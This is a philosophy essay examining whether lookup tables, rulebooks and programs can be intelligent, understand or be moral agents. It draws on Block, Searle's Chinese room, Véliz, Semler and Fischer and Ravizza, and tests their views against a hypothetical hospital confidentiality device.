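Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent". We ordinarily judge intelligence by what people say and do, and he has added a requirement about their insides. Block replies with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against the first and first against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, then copies the second grandmaster's answer back to the first board, and continues like this to the end. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones can't lose on one board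 without winning on the other. Spectators take him for a genius until they find out that he got the method from a comic book. Block argues that they change their minds about Jones without changing the meaning of "intelligent", because our concept of intelligence always allowed that a performance can mislead us by echoing somebody else's.

The story supports that and not much more. Jones is more like the radio than the string-searcher, because he depends on two grandmasters who see every move and couldn't play well without them. A behaviourist can therefore say that Jones lacks the capacity to play well, and so is no genius, without saying anything about a machine that has that capacity. Still, the story answers the charge of redefinition, because it shows that we already care where good moves come from.

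Block also draws on Putnam's work on words for natural kinds such as "gold" or "tiger", according to which something can look like a perfect specimen of a kind without belonging to it. A sceptic may find this chauvinist, since even if the machine isn't "intelligent", it may be "shmintelligent", which we aren't, and it isn't clear which is better. Block replies that the machine falls short because its processing lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires, not merely because it differs from us. He suggests that richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, and admits that he would like to be able to say more. But he doesn't think he needs a full account, just as we wouldn't need to know exactly what life is to reject a definition that implied paper clips were alive.

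Block isn't sure what he would say if we turned out to be such machines ourselves. Perhaps the word "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human beings, in which case he would have to admit that string-searchers are intelligent. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can grant that God would then exist and still remain an atheist. Block treats the possibility that we are string-searchers as far-fetched, asking whether anyone seriously believes that somebody long ago recorded both his arguments and the reader's objections and put them all into the reader's brain.

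Responding to an early version of the paper in 1978, Dennett made a more awkward suggestion, which was to keep the definition but require that a system reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. The string-searcher would probably fail this requirement. Block answers that the change doesn't defend behaviourism, because the new requirement is about the system's internal processing. The proposal is surprising coming from Dennett. An exhaustive table would have beliefs and desires by the test of his intentional stance, yet he apparently didn't want to call it intelligent.

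Block doubts that the amendment would even exclude all the impostors. A computer might calculate the path of every particle in someone's body and so work out what that person would type. It could keep going by solving the same equations repeatedly, with no exponential search. He thinks this computer arguably isn't intelligent either, though he admits he has only sketched the case.

### Is the fault in the machine's behaviour?

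Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If he is right, the example supports a version of behaviourism, and Wittgenstein was right that, for the purposes of psychology, the inner processes may be chaotic.

Whether Ben-Yami's claim is right depends largely on what "linguistic behaviour" covers. Suppose a nurse has two text lines, one to the ethicist and one to an exhaustive table of everything the ethicist would say in an hour. If linguistic behaviour is just the words sent in reply to the nurse's words, the lines don't differ within the hour, whatever the nurse asks. Ben-Yami's claim then can't be right, because Block has stipulated that there is no difference.

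But we often describe behaviour in a richer way. A secretary who reads out the ethicist's letter says the same words the ethicist would, but is reading aloud rather than giving advice. Similarly, it seems natural to say that the machine never answers anybody and only repeats things, which is a fault in its linguistic behaviour. To describe behaviour this way, however, we need to know where the words came from, and we can't learn that from the words themselves. A behaviourism that relies on such descriptions is much weaker than the view that the right capacities for behaviour are enough.

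Block's thesis is about the machine's processing, though, and not about where its words came from. He considers a string-searcher that came into being by a cosmic accident, with no programmers whose words it could repeat. He says that it would be just as unintelligent as the original, because its processing is equally elementary. Anyone who agrees can't attribute the original machine's lack of intelligence entirely to repetition. Someone who disagrees may suspect that the original example was persuasive mainly because its apparent intelligence could so easily be credited to the programmers.

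### A table that nobody wrote

McDermott accepts that a table written by people would only pass on their thoughts. Suppose an actor pretends to be Aunt Bertha and answers the judge directly. Everyone would call this cheating. Then suppose a crowd of actors records a reply to each possible first message, and a machine plays back the one that fits while they start recording the next round. The judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The actors could work two or three exchanges ahead, or finish the entire tree before the judge arrives. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to actors, so he doesn't think Block's contrast with the radio makes much difference.

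McDermott then proposes a table that no person wrote. Suppose cognitive scientists have a computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind that is as intelligent as she is. Programmers routinely use software that rewrites a program to run faster without changing what it does, for instance by replacing a loop with the separate steps it would have run. The conversation lasts an hour and the judge can type only finitely many things, so a long series of such rewritings would turn the model into a lookup table, a list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this and then this, print that". Each rewriting is mechanical and leaves the behaviour unchanged, so McDermott asks at which step the program is supposed to have lost its intelligence. He sees no plausible answer and concludes that the table is as intelligent as the model was.

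The argument shows that "it's only a lookup table" isn't a complete reason for calling something stupid, but it is less convincing as a proof that the table is intelligent. To fill in an entry, the rewriting software has to work out what the model would print after those particular messages, which means doing in advance the same calculations the model would have done during the conversation. If those calculations amount to thinking when the model does them live, the thinking was over before the judge arrived, and the table looks very much like the actors' recordings. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't settle the matter either, because a long enough series of steps might turn a rich process into an elementary one even though no single step does.

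In any case, this defence does not help the hospital device. A human wrote its entries, and by McDermott's own reasoning such a table relays her judgement some years later.

### From conversation to morality

To get a moral version of Block's argument, one replaces "sensible" with "morally sound" and the programmers with the ethicist. It then goes like this:

1. Suppose that being a moral agent is just having the capacity to reach a morally sound decision whatever the situation.
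2. An exhaustive table of the ethicist's decisions has that capacity.
3. None of the moral judgement in those decisions is the table's own.
4. A moral agent must be capable of moral judgement of its own.
5. So the table is not a moral agent, and the supposition in step 1 is false.

Step 1 makes a larger concession to behaviourists than Block did, because people mostly agree about whether a remark is sensible, while two thoughtful ethicists might disagree about the marathon runner. But the argument only needs the behaviourist to accept that the ethicist's own decisions are sound enough for a moral agent. The change of word also means that the moral version should use the tree, with one decision for each history. The string-searcher can harmlessly pick at random between two sensible remarks about hospitals. But if the ethicist had thought both "tell" and "do not tell" defensible in some situation,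 a machine that picked at random might disclose one patient's diagnosis and protect another's when there was no difference between them.

Step 2 assumes that somebody could write the table. Block considers the objection that the table would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's talk, and he replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. His reply doesn't settle whether it is logically possible to list moral decisions. Moral agents also do things besides talk, but so does the robot with a movement for every situation.

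For a table that the ethicist filled in, step 3 is true for the same reason that the pun belongs to Jones. She considered an urgent case with a relative at risk, and decided. Step 3 also covers a table that came about by accident, whose decisions would contain no one's judgement. The accidental table helps us check our reactions. If it seems no more of a moral agent than the ethicist's table, then the hospital device's problem isn't only that it borrows the ethicist's judgement.

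Block's paper doesn't supply step 4, the extra premise. He hardly needs a counterpart for intelligence, because intelligence in his sense is having thought or reason, and a machine whose every thought is somebody else's has none. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, makes the parallel claim that "to think is to think for yourself". The step is much less obvious for moral agency, which involves responsibility, because people are often responsible for things they did on somebody else's judgement. For example, if the nurse phones the brother because the ethicist advised it, the patient can still blame the nurse.

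Under the premise, a moral agent must be capable of judging for itself, but it need not do so in every decision. Otherwise the nurse would stop being a moral agent whenever she took advice. She was capable of her own judgement even then, since she could have wondered whether the ethicist was having a bad day, or whether the patient had a reason for his refusal that nobody had asked about. The exhaustive table prints such doubts when the conversation calls for them, but they are doubts that the ethicist had and wrote down.

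Brey and Himma would presumably accept the premise, since one requires moral deliberation and the other an understanding of moral concepts. Floridi and Sanders would reject it, but this hardly weakens the argument, as they don't claim that their agents are morally responsible. The most important opponents are behaviourists on the stronger reading. They would say that having moral judgement of one's own is just being able to decide well and defend the decision in any circumstances, so the table has it and step 3 is false. Block's example doesn't refute them, but they must accept that something can have moral judgement of its own even if another person composed its every decision, excuse and apology in advance, which most people find harder to believe than the premise.

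A philosopher might also reject step 4 by arguing that someone who could only defer to a wise authority would still be acting morally. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what is missing when a person only defers.

The rulebook is a harder case than the table. Its author didn't decide the marathon runner's case or any other individually, so the remark about Jones and his pun doesn't apply directly. But two sentences that never change are hardly the mechanisms for learning and solving problems that Block had in mind, and if richness is what matters, the rulebook has about as little of it as the table. His argument doesn't specify how much richness is enough. Unlike Searle, he thinks a system that works by manipulating symbols can be intelligent if the causal relations among its states mirror those among our mental states.

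## The Chinese room and the view that following rules gives no understanding

A program far more sophisticated than a lookup table can draw inferences, keep track of what has happened, and work out answers to questions its programmers never considered. Searle argues that these abilities would not give it any understanding. He argues against "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He does not object to "weak AI", which treats computers only as useful tools for studying the mind.

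### The argument

Searle's main example is a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though the story doesn't mention it. The program could give the same answer because it stored general information about restaurants.

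Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols with those in the first. Then they pass in a third batch, with rules for which symbols to hand back. He can follow the rules by looking only at the symbols' shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories in the usual way. From outside, his answers in both languages look equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

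The summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* has roughly this form:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The second premise is plausible because people can carry out a program by hand without knowing what it is for. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions for a human operator. The operator could produce good moves without knowing the rules of chess, or even that the game existed.

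Searle allows that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English stories well, French ones less well and German ones even less. But he thinks that a programmed computer, like an adding machine, understands nothing. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, he thinks, because our tools are extensions of our own purposes. A nurse who says that the hospital device "knows" about confidentiality would be speaking in the same way, and the device would be an extension of the ethicist's purposes.

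Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He also allows that something made of quite different materials might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denies only that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program.

### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, including the man, the rules, the stored symbols and his scratch paper. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block defends this reply by comparing the room to a company. Bill may never have sold uranium to North Korea, but it doesn't follow that his company hasn't.

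Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger". If he doesn't understand Chinese, Searle says, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

This inference isn't safe either, because part of a person may be able to do things the person can't. Jack Copeland's example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that parts of our brains solve the tensor equations that let us catch cricket balls, though most good fielders couldn't solve one on paper. Block says the man who had memorised the program would have two intelligent systems in one body and would be aware only of the English one's thoughts. The philosopher David Cole considers questions asked in Chinese, such as "How tall are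 you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't give Searle's height or describe his breakfast. If anyone understands these questions, it is someone with a different history, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that there is no such person.

Searle finds the systems reply very implausible. He says the only reason to believe in a Chinese-speaking subsystem is that the right answers come out, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that by the same reasoning we might have to say his stomach understands things, since at some level of description it processes information too. The stomach is a poor comparison because it can't hold a conversation. But Searle is right that the systems reply doesn't prove that the system understands anything. The reply does show a gap in his argument, because a defender of strong AI can say that running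 the program creates understanding without saying that the man understands.

### The robot and the brain simulator

The robot reply is to give the computer a body. A robot with cameras and arms could see hamburgers and pick them up, so its symbols would be connected to things in the world. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols come from a camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

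He is right about the concession, but the rest of his answer is weaker. On this reply, a symbol's meaning depends partly on its connections with things outside the room, so we should expect that a man who knows nothing about those connections can't tell what the symbols mean.

The brain-simulator reply imagines a program that copies, neuron by neuron, what happens in the brain of a Chinese speaker who reads a story and answers questions about it. If the program doesn't understand the story, it is hard to see how the speaker does. Searle finds this reply odd coming from supporters of AI, because he thought their whole idea was that we could explain the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then replaces the computer with a man operating a set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and Chinese answers eventually come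 out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the two together don't either. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but lacks the brain's causal power to produce understanding.

This answer relies heavily on the intuition that it is absurd for plumbing to understand a story. Cole imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious and knows what it is doing. He thinks his neurons would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understands English, and they would be wrong. Brains may well have some power that the pipes lack, but Searle leaves science to identify it. The reply is the hardest of the three for him, because the simulation differs from a Chinese speaker only in what it is made of and how its parts physically work.

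Searle concedes to behaviourists that if a robot behaved like a person in a wide range of situations, it would be rational to credit it with a mind as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks we would stop doing so once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. This fits the weaker reading of behaviourism, on which good conduct counts as evidence but facts about the mechanism can outweigh it.

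### A moral version of the room

Suppose the hospital replaces its device with a clerk in a back room. The nurse draws her three answers on a slip of paper, using a circle for "yes" and a square for "no", and pushes it through a slot. The clerk has the ethicist's rulebook in this form: *If the first mark is a circle, send back a star. If the first mark is a square, send back a star only if the second mark is a circle and the third is a square. Otherwise send back a cross.* A star means "tell" and a cross means "do not tell", but the clerk doesn't know this and thinks he is processing orders for the stockroom.

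On the evening before the marathon, a slip arrives with a square, a circle and a square. The clerk sends back a star, and the nurse phones the brother. The clerk has applied the ethicist's rules perfectly, but he doesn't know that there is a patient, let alone a brother with a weak heart. By Searle's reasoning, following the rules can't be enough to understand why the brother should be told. It isn't enough to act for moral reasons either, since the brother's danger wasn't the clerk's reason for sending the star, though doing his job may have been.

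Unlike the man in Searle's room, who knows no Chinese, the clerk may already be good at moral judgment. He could be a thoughtful adult with firm views about medical confidentiality. If someone told him what the slips were for, he could object to a verdict or refuse to go on. We might even blame him for never asking. He is a moral agent, but he would be one without the rulebook, so the example can show only that applying the rules adds no moral understanding.

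Teaching him to read the marks might not give him that understanding. He would then know that the patient refuses, that the brother is at risk and that the rulebook's verdict is "tell", but he might have no idea why it matters whether the disclosure can wait. In a footnote, Semler suggests a moral version of the Chinese room, in which the man can recognise moral reasons, give them weights and act accordingly, perhaps by following a moral rulebook, but lacks moral understanding. The hospital's clerk understands less than this man, because he recognises only shapes. To understand the verdict, he would have to learn what the marks mean and why the facts they describe matter morally.

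The systems reply looks hopeless here because the rulebook is so short. The system is just a clerk, a slip and a few sentences. If the clerk memorised the sentences, which would take him a minute, nobody would think that a second mind had formed in his head. A program that could discuss the violent brother as the ethicist would, and defend its advice to a sceptical nurse, would be enormously longer. The systems reply would be about as strong for that program as it was for Chinese.

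One could also enlarge the system to include the nurse, the managers and the ethicist. That system is more or less the hospital, and patients do blame hospitals. Some philosophers hold that corporations are moral agents even though they aren't conscious, but Semler points out that corporations have conscious members. The hospital also has a member who understands the rules because she wrote them, so even if the hospital is responsible, that wouldn't show that the rulebook understands anything.

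The robot reply is weaker here. If a camera at the bedside produced the slips, the marks would be connected to real patients, and this might be enough for a circle in second place to mean "at risk". It wouldn't explain why the risk is a reason to tell. A camera can detect a patient shaking his head, but that isn't enough to recognize that his refusal deserves respect. A robot that grew up among people might learn this as children do, by upsetting others and hearing why they were upset. This gives some hope for robots that learn, but not for the hospital's rulebook, which never changes.

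The brain-simulator reply becomes stronger in one way. A simulation of the ethicist's brain would go through the same pattern of steps, including any hesitation, that she would if the nurse phoned her about this patient tonight, rather than look up a decision she made years ago. The objection that the thinking was over before the case arose therefore doesn't apply. One can still suspect that the simulation doesn't care what happens to the brother, but the worry is then about whether it feels anything rather than whether it follows rules.

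### How Searle's argument differs from Block's

Searle and Block would both deny that the disclosure table understands anything, but for different reasons. Block objects to his conversation machine because looking up stored replies is an unintelligent way to produce them. Searle argues that no purely formal method would be sufficient for understanding, because a person could follow it without understanding. He says his point isn't that machines can give the same answers by different methods. His argument would apply equally if the clerk exchanged his rules for a list of the eight possible slips.

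| What produces the answers | Enough for understanding, on Searle's view? | Enough for intelligence, on Block's view? |
|---|---|---|
| An exhaustive table | no | no |
| The two-sentence rulebook | no | probably not |
| A program whose states are related to one another as the ethicist's mental states are | no | it could be |
| A machine with the same causal powers as a brain | yes | presumably |

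Someone who agrees with Block can therefore deny that a table is a moral agent and still expect engineers to build a moral agent one day, perhaps by programming an ordinary computer, but someone who agrees with Searle has to say that programming alone could never produce one, however the program worked.

Searle's conclusion is much stronger than Block's, and his argument is more vulnerable. The systems reply works against Searle because he asks about the man but draws a conclusion about the whole room. Block asks about the whole machine from the start, including its store of replies and the mechanism that searches them, so a critic can't appeal to a larger system. Someone can consistently reject the Chinese room argument and still think that an exhaustive table has no understanding.

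### Moral zombies

In 2010 Searle said the Chinese room shows that running a program isn't sufficient for consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument, which was about understanding, doesn't directly support this conclusion, since people who don't link understanding to consciousness might say that a program could create one without the other. Anyone who thinks that moral agents must be conscious therefore needs a separate argument, such as the one in Véliz's *Moral zombies* (2021).

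In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, protect the vulnerable and betray its friends just as people do, but without feeling pity, guilt or pain. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in the limited tasks they perform. In her view, neither algorithms nor moral zombies are moral agents, because they lack sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to experience pleasure and pain.

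Véliz argues that a moral agent must be able to govern itself and to answer to others for what it does, and that both require responsiveness to moral reasons. Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. For Véliz, the woman's struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no desire to help her and no idea what aching arms feel like. A reason has to matter to the agent, she argues, and nothing matters to a thing that can't feel. At most, its values would be items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. (The disclosure table contains even less, since it lists only verdicts.) For the same reason, she thinks an algorithm can't act from good or ill will, and so can't deserve praise or blame.

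Véliz thinks that we need some experience to draw on when we imagine what our actions will do to people, though we needn't have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. We may flinch at the thought of injuring somebody, or smile at the thought of making a friend happy, and these feelings motivate us. She follows David Hume in holding that beliefs can't motivate moral action without feelings. She says sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. Psychopaths can feel pain, but their lack of guilt and sympathy leaves them unable to appreciate morality.

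Some of her examples show less than she needs. She says that a self-driving car can't decide to enjoy a day in the countryside and that a killer robot can't become a pacifist. Both are true of machines built for narrow tasks, whether or not they feel anything. A moral zombie behaves exactly as a person would, so a zombie soldier could put down its rifle and argue against war.

Véliz accepts that zombies would appear to govern themselves and respond to reasons, so her case against them has to rest on feeling. She imagines a woman who asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz says it's unclear whether it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. The zombie doesn't seem to have understood her just as another person would, but it seems natural to say that it moved because she was in pain and would have stayed where it was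 if she had been comfortable.

Few people care whether a digital assistant really understands them, as long as it does what they ask. Véliz also argues that moral agency is different, because treating an algorithm as responsible may let the people behind it escape blame. This practical danger is real, but it doesn't show that an unconscious moral agent is impossible.

### Semler's reply

Semler imagines a team of philosophers and computer scientists trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except consciousness. She argues that they could succeed, because none of the four things a moral agent needs (action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding) requires experience.

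To act intentionally, the robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take her passport to Zurich because of this belief, without the belief feeling like anything. Likewise, a teacher who wants a marker pen to write on the whiteboard need not feel any longing for it, although desires may seem more closely tied to feelings than beliefs are.

The robot also needs moral concepts and related ones such as pain. People can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any, and Semler thinks the robot could have the concept of pain in a similar way. It would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain affects how people act. It wouldn't know what pain feels like, but she argues that it would know enough to work out its obligations and fulfil them.

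Semler answers Véliz's claim that an agent must feel the pull of a reason to be responsive to it. People often feel such a pull, but she denies that decisions depend on it. Feelings can mislead us, and sometimes we have to act against them. If we discovered that someone had made many sensitive moral decisions without any feeling influencing her, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to moral reasons. An unconscious agent wouldn't necessarily lack motivation either. It could want other people to do well, and it might even have more desires of this kind than selfish ones, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying those.

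Moral understanding is the most difficult of the four for Semler. She describes it as a set of abilities to follow moral explanations, give them and apply them in new cases, and says that none of these abilities requires experience. She also points out that we often understand the moral importance of experiences we can't imagine. For example, we understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though we don't know what its suffering is like. She then imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why and offers the victim compensation. She doesn't see why its inability to feel the victim's pain should stop us from holding it responsible.

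Véliz could reply that we understand the octopus's suffering only because we have suffered ourselves. Semler recognises the problem. The people in her examples are generally conscious and lack only a particular experience, and nothing that exists today has moral understanding without consciousness. She therefore calls her claim "to some extent, speculative". She also expects it to leave some theorists of responsibility unconvinced, namely those who give emotions a central role. (Himma, given his view of praise and blame, would presumably be one of them.)

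Semler thinks she has shifted the burden of proof, even if she hasn't proved that consciousness is unnecessary. Her opponents have to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough to understand that causing it is wrong. They also have to explain how having felt some pain helps anyone understand morality more broadly. The second demand is hard to meet, since stubbing a toe doesn't seem to teach anyone much about why it's wrong to break a confidence. Opponents can say more about the first. Semler assumes that the zombie *knows* that pain is bad, but someone sympathetic to Searle could say that it only produces the right sentences.

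### Consequences for the table

If Véliz is right, the disclosure table isn't a moral agent because it feels nothing. Even a perfect simulation of the ethicist's brain wouldn't be a moral agent unless it had feelings, so this objection isn't specific to tables.

Consciousness wouldn't supply everything the table lacks, either. The clerk is conscious and can feel pain, pity and guilt. Suppose the hospital gives him the eight rows in plain English and he applies them without ever thinking about the patients. The judgement that the marathon runner should know is still the ethicist's, and the clerk may be unable to say why she made it. Véliz can accept this, since she doesn't claim that sentience is sufficient for moral agency.

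If Semler is right, the table's lack of consciousness doesn't disqualify it, so anyone who denies that it is a moral agent must say what else it lacks. This is easy for the eight-row table, which can't explain its verdicts or deal with a new kind of case. (Semler herself says that cash machines and simple chatbots aren't moral agents.) The exhaustive table is much harder to dismiss, because it could do both within its limit. Its answer about the brother would change whenever the morally important facts changed, but only because somebody had already written a different answer for each case, so it's not obvious whether the table would be responding to reasons.

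## The view that a moral agent must respond to reasons

A sensible nurse tells the brother about his heart because he is running a marathon in the morning. If the race were a month away, she would go back to the patient first. Many philosophers think this sort of flexibility makes people responsible for what they do. They call it reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. On most versions of the view, a moral agent doesn't need a human brain or any particular feelings, though Véliz would say that only a being with feelings can respond to a moral reason.

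The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known version of this view. They wrote about people, but their account applies readily to the hospital's devices because its criteria are how something produces its decisions and what it would have done if the facts had been different.

### Control without alternatives

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes two kinds of control. A person has regulative control over an action if she really could have chosen and done something else. She has guidance control if she guides her own behaviour in a certain way, even if she could not have done anything else. Fischer thinks moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

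His main evidence comes from a type of example Harry Frankfurt invented in 1969. In Fischer's version (*Responsibility and the Actual Sequence*, 2012), Black wants Jones to vote for Obama and has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones showed any inclination to vote for somebody else, the chip would make him decide to vote for Obama. Jones decides on Obama by himself, so the chip does nothing. He couldn't have voted differently, yet he seems just as responsible for his vote as anyone else. On Frankfurt's explanation, we could remove the chip without changing what Jones did or why. He thought that if a fact doesn't help explain an action, we have no good reason to give it any weight when we judge the person.

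Critics doubt that Black really removes every alternative. If nothing determines Jones's choice in advance, he can at least begin to choose Romney before the chip stops him. If something does determine it, then calling him responsible may beg the question, since philosophers disagree about whether anyone is responsible for a choice that earlier events determined. Fischer supposes that the choice is determined but doesn't assume that determinism by itself removes alternatives. In his example, Jones always raises his left eyebrow shortly before choosing a Democrat and his right before choosing a Republican. Black sees the left eyebrow go up and doesn't intervene. Fischer argues that Jones now can't choose Romney, but that Black still doesn't help explain why Jones chooses Obama.

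If Fischer is right, we should look at the mechanism that actually led to the action, here Jones's ordinary deliberation, and ask how it would have worked in other situations. If Jones had learned, say, that Obama meant to close his local hospital, his deliberation might have led him towards Romney. The chip would then have interfered, but it isn't part of the mechanism. Fischer adds that these other situations matter only because they help to describe the mechanism Jones actually used. Similarly, we can call a glass fragile because it would break if somebody dropped it, even if nobody ever does.

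Fischer's view removes one objection to counting machines as moral agents. The hospital device could never have printed anything but "tell" for situation 6, and someone who thinks that responsibility requires real alternatives could dismiss it for that reason alone. Fischer can't dismiss it on that ground, because he doesn't think people need real alternatives to be responsible.

### Recognising a reason and acting on it

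Guidance control requires that the mechanism that produces an action be the agent's own and that it respond to reasons well enough. The first condition matters most when the judgement comes from somebody else. Fischer and Ravizza (1998) consider how responsive the mechanism must be.

A strong standard would require that whenever a person had sufficient reason to act differently, she would recognise the reason and act on it. This is too strict, because a nurse who gossips about a patient while knowing that she shouldn't would fail the standard, yet we blame her. A weak standard would require only one possible situation in which the person would act differently for a sufficient reason. Suppose a nurse would keep a patient's secret if he offered her fifty pounds, but not if he offered a hundred or begged her. She meets this standard, which is too weak because she doesn't seem to understand what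 counts as a reason for what.

Fischer and Ravizza therefore split the capacity into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to turn that recognition into a choice. As *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) explains, they require regular receptivity but only weak reactivity. Receptivity is regular if the mechanism lets the person recognise many reasons, including some moral ones, that form an understandable pattern. Weak reactivity requires at least one possible situation in which the mechanism would lead her to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. The gossip meets this standard because she sees all the reasons for keeping quiet and would surely act on one of them if, for instance, her manager were listening.

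The philosopher Alfred Mele thought that weak reactivity was too easy to satisfy. He imagined Fred, whose fear of open spaces is so strong that he hasn't left his house for ten years, even for his daughter's wedding. Fred is more afraid of fire, so if his house had been burning that day, he would have gone out and attended the wedding. He is therefore weakly reactive, but Mele doubted that he was responsible for staying at home. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) answer that Fred is responsible, though they wouldn't blame him, because a person can be responsible for something without deserving blame. They think his urge to stay inside is strong but not irresistible. They hold that "reactivity is all of a piece", meaning that if Fred's mechanism can react to a fire, it can also react to a wedding.

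Semler divides reasons-responsiveness into three parts instead of two. The agent must be sensitive to moral considerations, meaning that it can pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. It must recognise those features as reasons for or against doing something. It must also be able to change its decision accordingly, so that it would have decided differently if different reasons had been salient. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. If he notices the bystander's injury as a morally important fact, he has the first capacity. If he also treats the injury as a reason against taking the short route, he has the second. Someone can also have the second capacity but be weak in the first, since they may know that pain is a reason to stop but be bad at recognising it in people's faces.

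Semler calls the last of her three parts "regulative control", but Fischer uses the same term for access to real alternatives. Jones lacks regulative control in Fischer's sense but may well have it in Semler's. Semler's concept is close to Fischer and Ravizza's reactivity but requires more, including the ability to weigh competing reasons.

### How the hospital's devices do

The recording doesn't meet even the weak standard, because there is no situation in which a risk to the relative would make it play a different word.

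The disclosure table does well on reactivity. It prints "do not tell" in situation 5 and would have printed "tell" if the disclosure couldn't have waited, and Fischer and Ravizza require only one such case. It does worse on receptivity. It has no column for violence, so it prints "tell" even if the patient refuses because he is hiding from a violent brother. Regular receptivity doesn't require anyone to recognise every reason, but the pattern of reasons they recognise has to make sense. The table's verdict changes in response to a danger to the brother's heart but not a danger to the patient's life. If a nurse's decisions followed that pattern even after she had heard about the violence, we would doubt that she understood why either danger mattered.

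A technician could add a column for violence, doubling the table to sixteen rows, and the ethicist could fill in the new ones. The device would then fail when some other missing fact mattered, such as that a patient is refusing only because he is delirious. Each added yes/no column doubles the number of rows, so a table with twenty columns would need 2²⁰ rows, or a little over a million.

The exhaustive table avoids this problem within its limit, because it always gives the answer that the ethicist would have given. If receptivity depends only on which facts would change the answer, the table has regular receptivity, since its answers form the same pattern as a wise person's decisions. It also has more than weak reactivity, and does much better than the gossiping nurse would. If the ethicist was as wise as her colleagues believed, the table even meets the strong standard, which Fischer and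 Ravizza think is too demanding for human beings.

The central difficulty for the view is that a test that considers only what something would do in other circumstances can't exclude the exhaustive table. Someone who wants to exclude it must say what else responding to a reason involves. Their answer must not also exclude people such as nurses, who do a great deal from habit and whose hospitals expect them to follow rules that somebody else wrote.

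### Registering a fact without counting it as a reason

Semler's second component suggests one way to exclude the table. The device registers that the patient refuses, since the "no" in the first column helps to select the row. But nothing in it treats his refusal as counting against telling the brother. The technician could rename the columns A, B and C and the device would work as before. Someone who compares rows 6 and 8 can see that a risk to the relative counts in favour of telling, but the device never compares rows because it looks up only one.

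A scoresheet, which is another kind of rulebook, adds 1 point if the patient consents and subtracts 3 if he refuses. It adds 2 points if the relative is at risk and another 2 if the disclosure cannot wait, and the verdict is "tell" if the total is above zero. For the marathon runner the total is −3 + 2 + 2 = 1, so the verdict is "tell". The scoresheet agrees with the ethicist in all eight situations. In the scoresheet, the patient's refusal counts against telling the brother even when the other considerations outweigh it, whereas in the table it only helps identify which row applies, such as row 6.

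Nobody would call the scoresheet a moral agent. It doesn't explain why a refusal should subtract 3 points, and a shop could use the same arithmetic to decide which customers get a discount. The scoresheet shows only that something can reach the same verdicts as the table while giving each fact a separate weight.

Semler requires only the capacity to treat a fact as a reason, and people with good habits have that capacity even when they aren't using it. A nurse who has drawn the curtain round a bed ten thousand times doesn't weigh privacy against anything when she does it again. But she could give privacy as her reason if asked, and she would leave the curtain open if the patient were having a fit and the doctor needed to see him from across the ward. A nurse who mechanically applies the printed table isn't excluded either, because she treats at least one fact as a reason, that the hospital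 has told her to follow the table.

The exhaustive table could also produce the behaviour that shows this capacity in the nurse. It would print an excellent explanation of why privacy matters, and its verdict would change for the patient having a fit. Defenders of Semler's component therefore can't rely on what the table would print. They have to say that a fact counts as a reason only if something inside the system represents it and gives it weight across different decisions. This is a reasonable claim, but it is about inner processing, like Block's claim about intelligence.

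### Reasons that did their work earlier

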